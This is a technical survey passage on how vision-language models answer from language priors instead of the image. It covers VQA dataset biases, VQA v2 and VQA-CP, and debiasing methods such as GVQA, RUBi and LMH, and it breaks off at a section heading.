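# Language Priors Overriding Perception in Multimodal Models

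## What it means for a model to answer from language instead of the image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Sometimes a VLM answers a question about an image mostly from the question's wording and from what is usually true of the things the question mentions, with little use of the image. Researchers call this reliance on a language prior, and they have known about it since the first large datasets of questions about images appeared in 2015.

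The standard example is a model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a green banana in a photograph. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015), which introduced the best-known visual question answering dataset, already used the banana question as an example of one that can be answered "yellow" without looking at the picture. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette et al., 2019) described the extreme case, in which a model is so biased towards the question that it answers "yellow" for every banana because the training data contained too few bananas of other colours.

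A model's answer does not show whether it came from the image or from language. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a pirate who has an eagle on his shoulder. A model that answers "parrot" does so as fluently as one that answers "eagle", so the user cannot tell that the image played no part. Correct answers can also come from language alone, since a model will answer "yellow" for a photograph of a ripe banana whether or not it uses the image. The answers differ only on unusual images, which are often the ones that matter in medical scans and on the road.

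### The prior, the full prediction and grounding

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of giving an answer A to a text question Q about an image V. The model's full prediction, P(A|Q,V), is the probability it assigns to each answer given both the question and the image. The language prior, P(A|Q), is the probability it assigns to each answer given the question alone. For the banana question, P(A|Q) might be 95% for yellow and 5% for green.

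The prior in this sense differs from model to model. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, asked six models the same questions without images and found that agreement between models fell below 80%, so an image that contradicts one model's expectation may fit another's.

To estimate the prior, researchers usually run the same network without the image. *BTS* (2026), for example, deletes the image from the input but keeps the question and the words of the answer so far. The true prior, P(A|Q), is an average of P(A|Q,V) over all the images that might accompany the question, as *Residual Decoding* (2026) writes it. Running the network without the image gives only an estimate of this, because the network was not trained to compute that average when the image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) observes that the network's training data never contained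 a missing image.

A model's blind baseline is its score on a visual benchmark when it receives no images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% on 960 items without the image and 57–94% with it. A few of the models cannot run on text alone, so they received a plain gray picture instead. The items came with answer options, so some of the blind score comes from lucky guesses. People can also answer some visual questions blind. In the 2015 study by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, people who never saw the picture answered about 41% of questions correctly, compared with 83% for people who did. A high blind baseline therefore reflects the questions as well as the model.

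A blind baseline does not show whether the model uses the image on a given item when it has one. An answer is grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the image, so that changing that content changes the answer. One can test this by intervening on the image, for example by recolouring a yellow banana green, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking its colour again. If the model still answers "yellow", its original answer was correct but not grounded. Recolouring the tablecloth should not change the answer.

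Vankadaru and DuTell made edits of this kind. When they converted only the eagle to grayscale, one model's answer no longer matched the image, but across their test images, graying an equal area elsewhere barely changed the models' preferences. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) had earlier approximated the same test with natural photographs. It paired each question with two similar images that call for different answers, so a model without access to the image must get at least one wrong.

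A grounded answer can still draw on the question. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) separate what a question tells a model to recognise in the image from which answers it makes plausible. "What colour is the banana?" directs attention to the banana and rules out "three" and "tennis". This is harmless, but it becomes a problem when the model gives the most plausible colour instead of identifying the colour in the picture.

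### How an image enters a language model

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. According to *LRCP* (2026), most current large models share one version of this design.

1. The encoder cuts the image into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. It then refines each vector using the others. At that patch size, an image of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 patches.
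2. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the open model family that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, the projector also merges each block of two by two vectors into one, which would leave 256 "visual tokens".
3. The visual tokens join the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence.
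4. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

The probability of an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … is the product of the terms P(yⱼ | V, Q, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁). At each step, the context contains the image V, the question Q and the earlier answer tokens, but nothing in the design forces the model to use the image. Without the visual tokens, it is still a complete language model that can finish the sentence "The banana is".

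Training rewards use of the image only indirectly. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the training objective scores predictions of text tokens and leaves out visual tokens. An image therefore affects the score only where it helps predict text, and other text is often enough for that. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* states formally that, among all models that ignore the image, the one that outputs P(A|Q), the probability of each answer given only the question, has the lowest expected error. If the images in a dataset add little to what the questions already give away, that model scores almost as well as the best possible one, and more data of the same kind will not widen the gap. Across the paper's ten domains, the gain in accuracy from the image ranged from about 1 to 77 percentage points.

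Most of the training material is text as well. The language model inside Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) trained first on 15 trillion tokens of pure text, then on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. In smaller tests with a fixed budget, using 10% vision and 90% text from the start worked better than an even mix introduced in the last fifth of training. If the full run also used 10% vision in the mixed stage, visual material made up about a twentieth of everything the language model trained on. Developers keep the share of text high partly to protect language skills. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) cites earlier work that kept at least 70% text because models otherwise lost some language ability.

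Some models now train on images and text together instead of having images added to a finished language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that the newer Qwen3.5 was trained natively on interleaved text, images and video. Mixing in images earlier does not guarantee that a model will use them, though. Kimi K2.5 also had mixed training, but its developers report that visual inputs were "sometimes ignored" after a round of text-only fine-tuning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that require the image.

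### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Suppose again that the banana is green and the model answers "yellow". One possibility is that perception failed. The banana is tiny or the light is poor, so the encoder's output gives the language model no usable information about the banana's colour.

Another possibility is prior override, in which the image contains evidence for one answer but the model gives a different one favored by its language prior. Ma and colleagues show what looks like a clear case, a picture of a boy who has written 110 as his answer to a sum. When asked what the boy wrote, most mainstream models gave 114, the correct result.

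That definition concerns behaviour, which alone cannot establish whether the model perceived the object. Published schemes also classify errors differently. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has one category for the right object with a wrong attribute, such as colour, and another for answers that follow from statistical expectation. A green banana reported as yellow seems to fit both. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) checks whether a middle layer of the network carries the right answer, but it labels any error in the direction of the model's usual bias a prior override, whatever that layer carries. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) argues that many errors blamed on perception occur later, when the model should connect evidence it has perceived to a decision. A reported rate of prior override may therefore include failures to see the object, unless the paper's method could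 exclude them.

Missing-image answering differs because there is no image for the prior to override. The upload fails or the user forgets to attach the file, and the model still describes, say, a banana. *MIRAGE* (2026), which found this behaviour in every frontier model it tested, counts a case only if the answer describes the nonexistent image with no sign of doubt and no mention of an assumption, so the user has no warning that anything went wrong. The invented image may also be atypical. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests that because people tend to publish noteworthy images, a model that invents a missing one will lean towards noteworthy findings. If the missing image were a medical scan, the model would describe disease more often than health.

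In the fourth failure, the model adds invented details to its description of a real image. For example, it correctly reports a green banana but also mentions a bowl of apples beside it, where the photograph shows only bare table. *MIRAGE* reserves "hallucination" for errors like this, in which the model embellishes an input that exists. The apples may well have come from the language prior, since fruit often comes in bowls, but the answer about the banana's colour can still be fully grounded in the image.

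### When relying on the prior is correct

None of this makes the prior a defect. Ma and colleagues describe it as a by-product of training that also carries the world knowledge a model reasons with, and a person looking at a dim photograph uses the same kind of knowledge. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine it with the image. For two candidate colours:

odds after seeing the image = prior odds × strength of the image's evidence

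The strength of the evidence for green is the probability of this image if the banana were green, divided by its probability if the banana were yellow. With a prior of 95:5, the odds start at 19 to 1 for yellow.

| Evidence for green | Probability of yellow | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|
| none (1 to 1) | 95% | 5% |
| 10 to 1 | 66% | 34% |
| 19 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 to 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2% | 98% |

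Yellow remains the better guess even when the evidence favors green by 10 to 1. An ideal reasoner with this prior, looking at a murky photograph of a green banana, would say "yellow" and be wrong, so one wrong answer on one unusual image proves little. A sharp photograph in daylight should provide evidence of thousands to one or more, and the prior should then hardly affect the answer.

A model can therefore go wrong by giving the image the wrong weight. Suppose it gives the image half its proper weight, meaning that it takes the square root of the evidence ratio. Evidence of 100 to 1 then counts as 10 to 1, and the model assigns yellow a probability of 66% when it should assign 16%. Vankadaru and DuTell found that image clarity and prior strength combine roughly additively, as Bayes' rule implies on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't show that the weights are right, and the two factors together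 explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items.

The prior can also be wrong for the setting. A 95:5 prior may suit a supermarket shelf, but not a warehouse where bananas arrive unripe. For the boy's sum, the relevant prior is about what children write down, which includes mistakes. The correct result should get some weight, but surely not enough to override a legible 110.

A model's wording can also misrepresent where its answer came from. "The banana is yellow" reads as a report of what the picture shows, even when it is a 66% guess. "The photo is too dark to be sure, but bananas are usually yellow" draws on the same prior without misleading the user. This distinction matters most when the image is missing. "Yellow" might be right 19 times out of 20, but it would still be a false report, because the user asked about a photograph that the model never received.

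## How visual question datasets taught models to skip the image

Any collection of questions about photographs will contain some language prior, because some answers are more common than others in the world. Most bananas, for example, are yellow. The first large VQA dataset had a much stronger prior than these regularities alone would produce, partly because of how people wrote its questions.

### Writing questions with the picture in view

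Agrawal and colleagues built the dataset in 2015 from 204,721 photographs in COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. They showed the photographs to crowd workers and described a "smart robot" that could recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions. Each worker had to write a question that would stump the robot but that anyone looking at the photograph could easily answer. In pilot studies the researchers had also tried describing a toddler or an alien instead, but the robot drew the most interesting and varied questions. The instructions also told workers to ask only questions that require the image to answer. Three workers wrote one question each per photograph, for a total of 614,163, and ten other people answered each question in a word or a short phrase.

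The scoring rule for a model's answer was

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

so any answer that three of the ten people gave earned full marks. This is generous to common answers. "Yes" made up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions, but a program that always said "yes" scored 70.81% on them.

Telling workers to write questions that required the image did not work as intended, because they were looking at the image while they wrote. People mostly ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about pictures that contain clock towers, so the question gives away the answer. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues drew attention to this problem, now known as visual priming bias, in *Yin and Yang* (2015). Goyal and colleagues later found that the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes"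 without reading the rest or looking at the picture scored 87%.

*Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) also used COCO photographs, but its questioners saw only a one-sentence caption. Among the yes/no replies, 46.96% were "yes", compared with 61.40% in VQA by the paper's count. The comparison is rough, since the questions formed part of a conversation and the replies were free-form, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if seeing the picture had caused VQA's higher share of "yes" answers.

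Priming does not explain every skew. Goyal and colleagues report that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Some of this presumably comes from what people photograph and which photographs COCO's makers selected. Much of the skew is specific to the dataset rather than true of the world, as a comparison of people and networks answering without the image shows. People relying only on common sense answered about 41% of all questions correctly, as noted in the previous section. A network that received only the question scored 50.39%, after training on hundreds of thousands of the dataset's own answers. On "How many" questions the gap was wider, at 30.45% for people and 43.78% for the network.

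Adding the image raised the network's overall score to 57.75%. The gain came from questions such as "What color", where accuracy rose from 33.37% to 43.53%. On "How many" and "Is the" questions, the network did slightly worse with the image than without it.

### How the models of 2016 behaved

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested how much three models that did receive the image relied on it. The first was the 2015 network, which had an accuracy of 54%. The second, with 57%, used attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to some regions of the image than to others. The third, with 60%, was MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling), which also used attention and had won that year's VQA Challenge.

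In one test, the researchers gave the models the full image and revealed each question a few words at a time. After seeing only the first half of the question, the 2015 network already gave the same answer as it did to the full question in 40% of cases, the attention model in 49% and MCB in 45%. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the 2015 network answered "2" after the words "How many" and never changed its answer. The most common human answer was "3", but the scoring rule still gave the network 90% of the marks because a few of the ten people had said "2".

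A model that answers early may still have used the image, since it had the image from the start. The other main test measured more directly whether the image affected the answer. The researchers took the 263 questions that occurred with at least 25 different images, such as "How many zebras?", and counted how often a model repeated its answer. The 2015 network gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% for the attention model and 40% for MCB.

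A repeated answer can still be correct, though. Workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered with snow, so a model that always answers "snow" is always right. On questions where a model gave the same answer for just over half of the images, accuracy was 56% for the 2015 network, 60% for the attention model and 73% for MCB, in each case higher than the model's overall average. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that ignores the image from one that correctly detects snow each time, but it does show that repeating an answer did little to lower accuracy.

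The further the correct answer was from the answers to similar training questions, the lower the models' accuracy. The correlation between this distance and accuracy was −0.62 for the 2015 network and the attention model and −0.47 for MCB. For example, one test photograph showed green safety cones, but the most similar training questions all had the answer "orange", and the 2015 network answered incorrectly.

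Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that this behaviour is "in some sense" correct, since the training objective is meant to capture the statistics of the dataset.

### Why training picks up the question first

These models chose from a fixed list of frequent answers, 1,000 of them in the 2015 network. Training lowers the loss, −log P(correct answer), averaged over the dataset. A network that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9. From there the loss can fall in two stages:

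ln 1000 → H(A|Q) → H(A|Q,V)

H(A|Q) is the loss of a model that outputs exactly the language prior, and H(A|Q,V) is the loss of the best possible model with both inputs. The image can only help with the second stage, reducing the loss from H(A|Q) to H(A|Q,V). A network doesn't have to complete the stages in order, but the first is much easier. On the 2015 dataset, a lookup table that gave the most common answer for each type of question, judged by its opening words, scored 37.54%. A network that received only the image scored 28.13%, less than the 29.66% for always answering "yes". A model can infer almost nothing about the answer from a photograph of a tennis match until the question establishes whether to look for a sport, a colour or a number. Early in training, a network can therefore learn from a few words of the question before it can make use of the image.

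Learning to predict answers from the question also weakens the training signal for learning from the image. For example, "yes" is correct for 98% of the "Is there a clock" questions. If the network is choosing only between "yes" and "no", each training example corrects its output by 1 minus the probability it gave the correct answer. At the start this correction is 0.5. Once the network has learned to say "yes" with 98% confidence, the correction is 0.02 on photographs with clocks and 0.98 on the one photograph in fifty without. The average correction is then about 0.04, less than a tenth of its original size, even though the network may not yet be able to recognise a clock.

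Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed a general version of this account in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. They hypothesised that a network with two inputs comes to rely on whichever it learns from faster, then stops learning to use the other. To measure reliance, they replaced one input's contribution with its average over the training set and recorded the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from depth, while the depth branch lost 1% without information from colour. Changing the training procedure to even out the two learning speeds made the networks generalise better on three datasets, which is reasonable evidence that the difference in speed helps cause the imbalance. None of the three was a VQA dataset, and the paper cites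 VQA only as a motivating case, so applying the hypothesis to VQA is an inference, though the lookup-table score makes it plausible.

The order of learning still matters in newer designs, where the language model trains on text long before it sees images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compared models given different amounts of text-only training, up to 800 billion tokens, before images were added. With more text-only training, the question text attended less to the image, especially in the middle and deep layers. Attention is only an indirect sign of what an answer depends on, but *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) also links the early VQA findings to the weak grounding of current VLMs.

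### Giving each question a second image

If models learn the shortcut from the data, one remedy is to change the data so that the answers to each question vary. This raises the uncertainty in P(A|Q), the probability of an answer given the question, and not just in P(A), its overall probability. Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers across the dataset would not be enough, because the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" could still be "yes" 98% of the time, offset by questions beginning "Is the man standing", for which the answer was "no" 69% of the time.

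Zhang and colleagues had done this for yes/no questions about clipart scenes. They asked workers to change a scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. On the resulting dataset, language alone did no better than chance. Workers could not edit photographs this way, so Goyal and colleagues had them look for a second photograph instead:

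1. An image-recognition network converted every photograph into a vector, and the researchers found the 24 nearest neighbours of each one.
2. A worker saw these 24 photographs with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman in the picture.
3. Ten new people answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became its label.
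4. If none of the 24 would do, the worker marked the question "not possible".

The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original (now VQA v1). The entropy of the answers within each question type, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average.

Goyal and colleagues then tested existing models on VQA v2. They also trained the models on a subset of v2 about as large as v1, to separate the effect of balance from that of size.

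| Model | Train v1, test v1 | Train v1, test v2 | Train half of v2, test v2 | Train v2, test v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |
| Attention model | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| 2015 network | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |

When only the test set changed, MCB's accuracy fell from 60.36 to 54.22. The question-only model, which never sees the pictures, fell slightly more, from 48.21 to 41.40. Most of MCB's drop therefore probably came from a prior that no longer predicted the answers as well, rather than from the difficulty of telling similar photographs apart. Accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, where MCB dropped from 81.20 to 70.40. On v1, the four best entries in the 2016 challenge had scored within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that the priors had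 made quite different models score alike.

Training on v2 brought MCB back to 59.14, close to its original score, and the paired images made the image contribute more to its accuracy. MCB's lead over the question-only model on the v2 test was 12.8 points after training on v1, 14.6 after training on the same amount of balanced data, and 16.1 after training on all the balanced data.

The pairs also allow a stricter version of the 2016 repetition test. People chose the two images in each pair because their answers differ, so repeating an answer is always a mistake. When trained on v1, the attention model gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. When trained on v2, it repeated its answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

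### The priors that balancing could not reach

Workers marked 22% of the questions "not possible". Sometimes the object the question asked about was so small that the neighbouring photographs, though similar overall, did not contain it. In other cases the alternative answer was too rare. Goyal and colleagues give the example of "What color is the banana?", for which workers often had no photograph to choose with an answer other than "yellow".

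The failures are not random, so this matters more than one would expect from the 22% figure. Suppose that all 24 neighbours fit the question and that each independently has the same probability of having the usual answer.

| Share of images with the usual answer | Chance that all 24 neighbours have it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 98% | 62% |

Real neighbours resemble the original and each other, so the true chances of finding no counterpart are probably higher. The procedure works well for mild priors, but its results are worst when the prior is extreme. The banana question stayed in the dataset without a green counterpart, so a model trained on v2 can still answer "yellow" correctly without using the image. Showing workers more than 24 photographs would have helped, but Goyal and colleagues doubted that it would solve the problem. COCO may contain no photograph for which the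 answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

About 9% of pairs failed because the ten new people gave the original answer again, either because they disagreed with the worker who had picked the photograph or because that worker had made a mistake. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, put the share of questions that balancing missed at 29%, which equals the 22% plus 9% of the remaining questions. They also argued that the method left the answers to open questions largely unbalanced. They reported that blind models still correctly answered 67% of the yes/no questions in v2 and 27% of the open ones.

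Balancing each question also doesn't remove shortcuts that involve the image. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) searched the v2 training data for simple rules that predict the answer, mostly from shallow combinations of question and image, and then identified the validation questions on which these rules fail. UpDown, a standard VQA model, scored 63.52% on the whole validation set but 33.91% on these counterexamples. Such a model uses the image, so it would pass a test that only checks whether the image affects its answers, but it may be relying on a cue that usually accompanies the answer instead of the content that determines it.

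### Making the prior fail at test time

Even a well-balanced dataset will reward a model for memorising any remaining prior if its training and test questions come from the same pool, because the same prior will be in both. In 2017, Agrawal and colleagues therefore kept the existing images and questions and changed only which ones a model trains on. They made a new version of each of the two VQA datasets and called them VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

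They pooled the training and validation questions and put all those with the same opening words and the same answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into a different group. Each group then goes entirely to training or entirely to test. A greedy procedure does the sorting:

1. Add the next unassigned group to the test set.
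2. List the words in the test groups' question types and answers that do not yet occur in any training group.
3. Add to the training set whichever unassigned group covers most of these words.
4. Repeat until the test set holds about a third of the data, and give the rest to training.

The coverage step keeps the test fair. In v2, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover almost 96% of the test answers. For example, "black" might be an answer to questions that begin "What color are the" in training and "What color is the" in the test. The training data would then include the word and the colour, but not as an answer to the second type of question. For questions about sports, the most frequent answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

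Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on the new split. The training sets are about the same size (438,000 questions in VQA-CP v2 and 443,000 in VQA v2), so a shortage of data does not explain the drop.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| 2015 network | 51.61 | 19.73 |
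| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The lookup table in the first row should score zero by construction, and it gets 8.76 only because people sometimes disagree about the answer. SAN, a widely used attention model, lost more than half of its score. The 2015 network scored less than four points above the model with no image. The models' ranking also changed. Neural Module Networks, which assemble a network from specialised parts for each question, scored slightly below SAN on VQA v2 but above it on VQA-CP v2.

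MCB's results by answer type are more informative than its total. On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, it fell from 51.76 to 40.57, so it kept a good part of its ability after the change. It fell from 37.47 to 11.96 on number questions, and from 77.91 to 41.01 on yes/no questions, which is below chance. A model that had only lost a useful hint would score near chance, so MCB must be following the old prior where that prior is now wrong.

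Hudson and Manning thought that the VQA-CP split might be unfair. If a model can't make out the answer, an educated guess is legitimate, and VQA-CP penalises it for learning something true about its training data. The objection has some merit, because the image features of 2016 may not have captured the evidence, even though it is usually in the picture, as people who can see the picture answer most VQA questions correctly. A model that falls back on the prior because its vision is poor loses points on VQA-CP in the same way as a model that perceives the right answer and overrides it. The collapse in scores shows how much they depended on the prior, but not whether the models failed to perceive the answer or overrode it.

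Hudson and Manning generated the questions in their own dataset, GQA, from detailed annotations of each photograph. They evened out the answers within each group of similar questions, but did not make the answer distributions differ between training and test. A network that saw only the questions still scored 42.1%, compared with 54.1% for strong VQA models and 89.3% for people. Most researchers who wanted to weaken the prior nevertheless tested their methods on VQA-CP, beginning with Agrawal and colleagues, who introduced their model GVQA alongside it. But an answer that is common for a question type in VQA-CP's training set tends to be rare for that type in its test set, and a method can exploit this reversal to score higher without making better use of the image.

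## Training methods designed to weaken the language prior

A debiasing method is a change to training or inference meant to make a model rely less on the language prior. The best-known early methods date from 2017 to 2020, and each is based on an assumption about how the prior influences the answer.

Most of these methods modify UpDown, the standard model at the time. An object detector first picks out up to 36 regions of the image and describes each with a vector. UpDown then weights the regions by their relevance to the question, combines them and chooses an answer. With ordinary training, it scores about 63% on VQA v2 and 40% on VQA-CP v2.

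### Separating recognition from the choice of answer

Agrawal and colleagues designed GVQA (Grounded VQA) on the assumption that models go wrong because a single network learns both what to look for in the image and which answers are plausible. GVQA gives these two jobs to separate modules. For "What color is the dog?", it works as follows:

1. A rule strips off the question type, "What color is the", and leaves "dog".
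2. A vision module receives only this remainder and the image. It locates the dog and runs about 2,000 detectors, which might report "black", "dog" and "furry".
3. A language module reads the whole question without the image and predicts which of 50 clusters the answer belongs to, in this case colours.
4. A final module combines the two outputs and answers "black".

GVQA's vision module never receives the words "What color is the", so it cannot learn which colour is usually the answer to questions that begin that way. For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", GVQA extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether its detectors found any in the image.

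This yes/no check produced most of the improvement. On the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v2, GVQA scored 57.99, while SAN, the attention model it builds on, scored 38.35. On questions with answers other than yes/no or numbers, the score rose only from 21.74 to 22.14. Replacing the key-word extraction with an ordinary trained network lowered yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP v1 by 28.76 points. The overall gain averaged 7.14 points over four new versions of VQA-CP v2, so it was not specific to one split. But GVQA scored almost four points below SAN on VQA v2, and its specialised modules were hard to transfer to newer models.

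### Removing the answer from the question's encoding

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, looked for a method that would work with any model. A VQA model first converts the question into a vector. If a small network can predict the answer from that vector alone, the vector must contain the language prior. They therefore attached such a network and trained the two against each other. The question-only network learns to predict the answer as well as it can, while the question encoder learns to make that prediction fail without harming the main model's own answers. The main model minimises

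L(main) − λ₁ · L(question only) − λ₂ · [H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)]

where each L is a prediction loss and the λs set the strength of the two penalties. The last term rewards the model for being more certain with the image than the question-only network is without it. Only the question encoder responds to the two penalty terms, because the other parts could satisfy the last one simply by becoming overconfident.

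The method assumes that the prior can be removed from the question vector, but the same vector also has to convey that "What color" calls for a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that a large λ₁ erased this information too. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) give an example of the damage, in which their model answered "beach" to a question that called for an animal. Their model also had trouble with a question about mustard, where the prior that mustard is yellow would have helped.

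Training SAN against a question-only network removed information from SAN's question vectors. That network's accuracy on the training set was 13.85%, compared with 24.84% for one that used the question vectors of an ordinary SAN. SAN's score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 24.96 to 33.29. UpDown gained much less overall because its score rose 23 points on yes/no questions but fell more than 10 on questions with other answers.

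### Letting a second model absorb the prior

Another approach reduces what the main model gains by learning the prior, without changing the question vector. During training, a second model that receives only the question contributes to the prediction. When the question alone is enough to predict the answer, this bias model already supplies it, so the main model has little left to learn. At test time, researchers use only the main model.

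In RUBi, Cadene and colleagues used the bias model as a mask. For each possible answer, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the main model's score for that answer:

training score(a) = main score(a) × σ(question-only score(a))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" for a yellow banana from 0.8 to 0.94, which lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, the mask gives more weight to the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The network therefore learns less from the yellow banana and more from the green one.

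RUBi raised its baseline model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%. Sampling the training questions so that the answers within each question type were equally common achieved part of this gain without a mask, reaching 42.11%. RUBi also barely changed which image regions the model attended to. The baseline's agreement with people's maps of the relevant regions rose from 0.431 to 0.443, and UpDown's fell slightly. People's maps agree with each other at 0.623 on the same scale.

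Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combined the two models as probabilities. If the bias model gives answer a the probability b(a) and the main model gives it p(a), the simplest ensemble is

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)

meaning that one multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training minimises −log p̂(correct answer) and adjusts only the main model.

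Suppose that a banana can be yellow, green or brown, that the bias model gives these 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and that the main model has learned nothing and gives each one third. Multiplying by equal thirds changes nothing after rescaling, so the ensemble also outputs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. As in ordinary training, the push that an example gives to the score of the correct answer (the gradient) is 1 minus that answer's probability, here p̂. For a yellow banana this is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and for a green one it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Without the bias model it would be 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, for both. The effect on 100 training bananas, of which 80 are yellow, 10 green and 10 brown, is as follows:

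| | Main model alone | With the bias model |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards the right answer, yellow banana | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Push towards the right answer, green or brown banana | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Share of these pushes that comes from green and brown bananas | 20% | 53% |
| Net push on the score for "yellow" over all 100 | +46.7 | 0 |

The last row subtracts the downward pushes on "yellow" that come from green and brown bananas. With the bias model, the upward and downward pushes cancel, so favouring "yellow" in general does not lower the main model's loss. The main model can lower the loss further only by using something in the image that distinguishes the green bananas from the yellow ones. In their VQA experiments, Clark and colleagues treated each possible answer as a separate two-way decision, but a main model that starts at 50% on each answer gives the same 0.2 and 0.9.

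On VQA-CP v2, this product of probabilities raised accuracy only from 39.18% to 39.93%. The method assumes that, once the answer is known, the features the bias model uses carry no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails, using an artificial text task with three classes. They added a marker that usually gave away the class, and a second marker that showed when the first was random. When the first marker was random, the main model learned to counteract the bias model, and gave the class that marker indicated a probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%.

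They therefore let the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each example:

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)^g

The weight g is a positive number that the main model computes from the image and question. When g = 1, the formula is the simple product, and as g approaches 0, the bias model loses its influence. This version, called learned-mixin, scored 48.69. Its weights were higher on average where the bias model was likely to be right. For example, g was 0.87 for a question about a white door and 0.11 for one about a purple tennis court.

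But the main model can also set g close to 0 and learn the prior itself, as in ordinary training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the entropy of the bias model's weighted distribution, b(a)^g after rescaling. The penalty is smallest when that distribution is sharply peaked, so it pushes g up. This method, LMH, scored 52.05. They chose the penalty's strength on the test set, as earlier work on VQA-CP had done, because the dataset has no validation set with a different prior.

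The penalty can make g too large. With it, the weights for the door and the tennis court rose to 4.32 and 2.34. In the banana example, g = 2 changes the bias model's probabilities for yellow, green and brown from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015. Only 80% of the bananas are yellow, so the main model has to compensate. When it cannot detect the colour, the ensemble fits the training data best if the main model gives yellow 6% and green and brown 47% each. Once the bias model is removed, the main model is left with a prior against yellow.

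Results on VQA v2, where the training prior still holds, fit this account. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports scores of 63.48 for UpDown, 63.26 for learned-mixin and 56.35 for LMH, with LMH's drop concentrated in yes/no questions. Niu and colleagues also concluded that the penalty makes the model over-correct. The size of the drop is less certain, because *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports 61.64 for a rerun of LMH with the official code.

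### Teaching a model which regions matter

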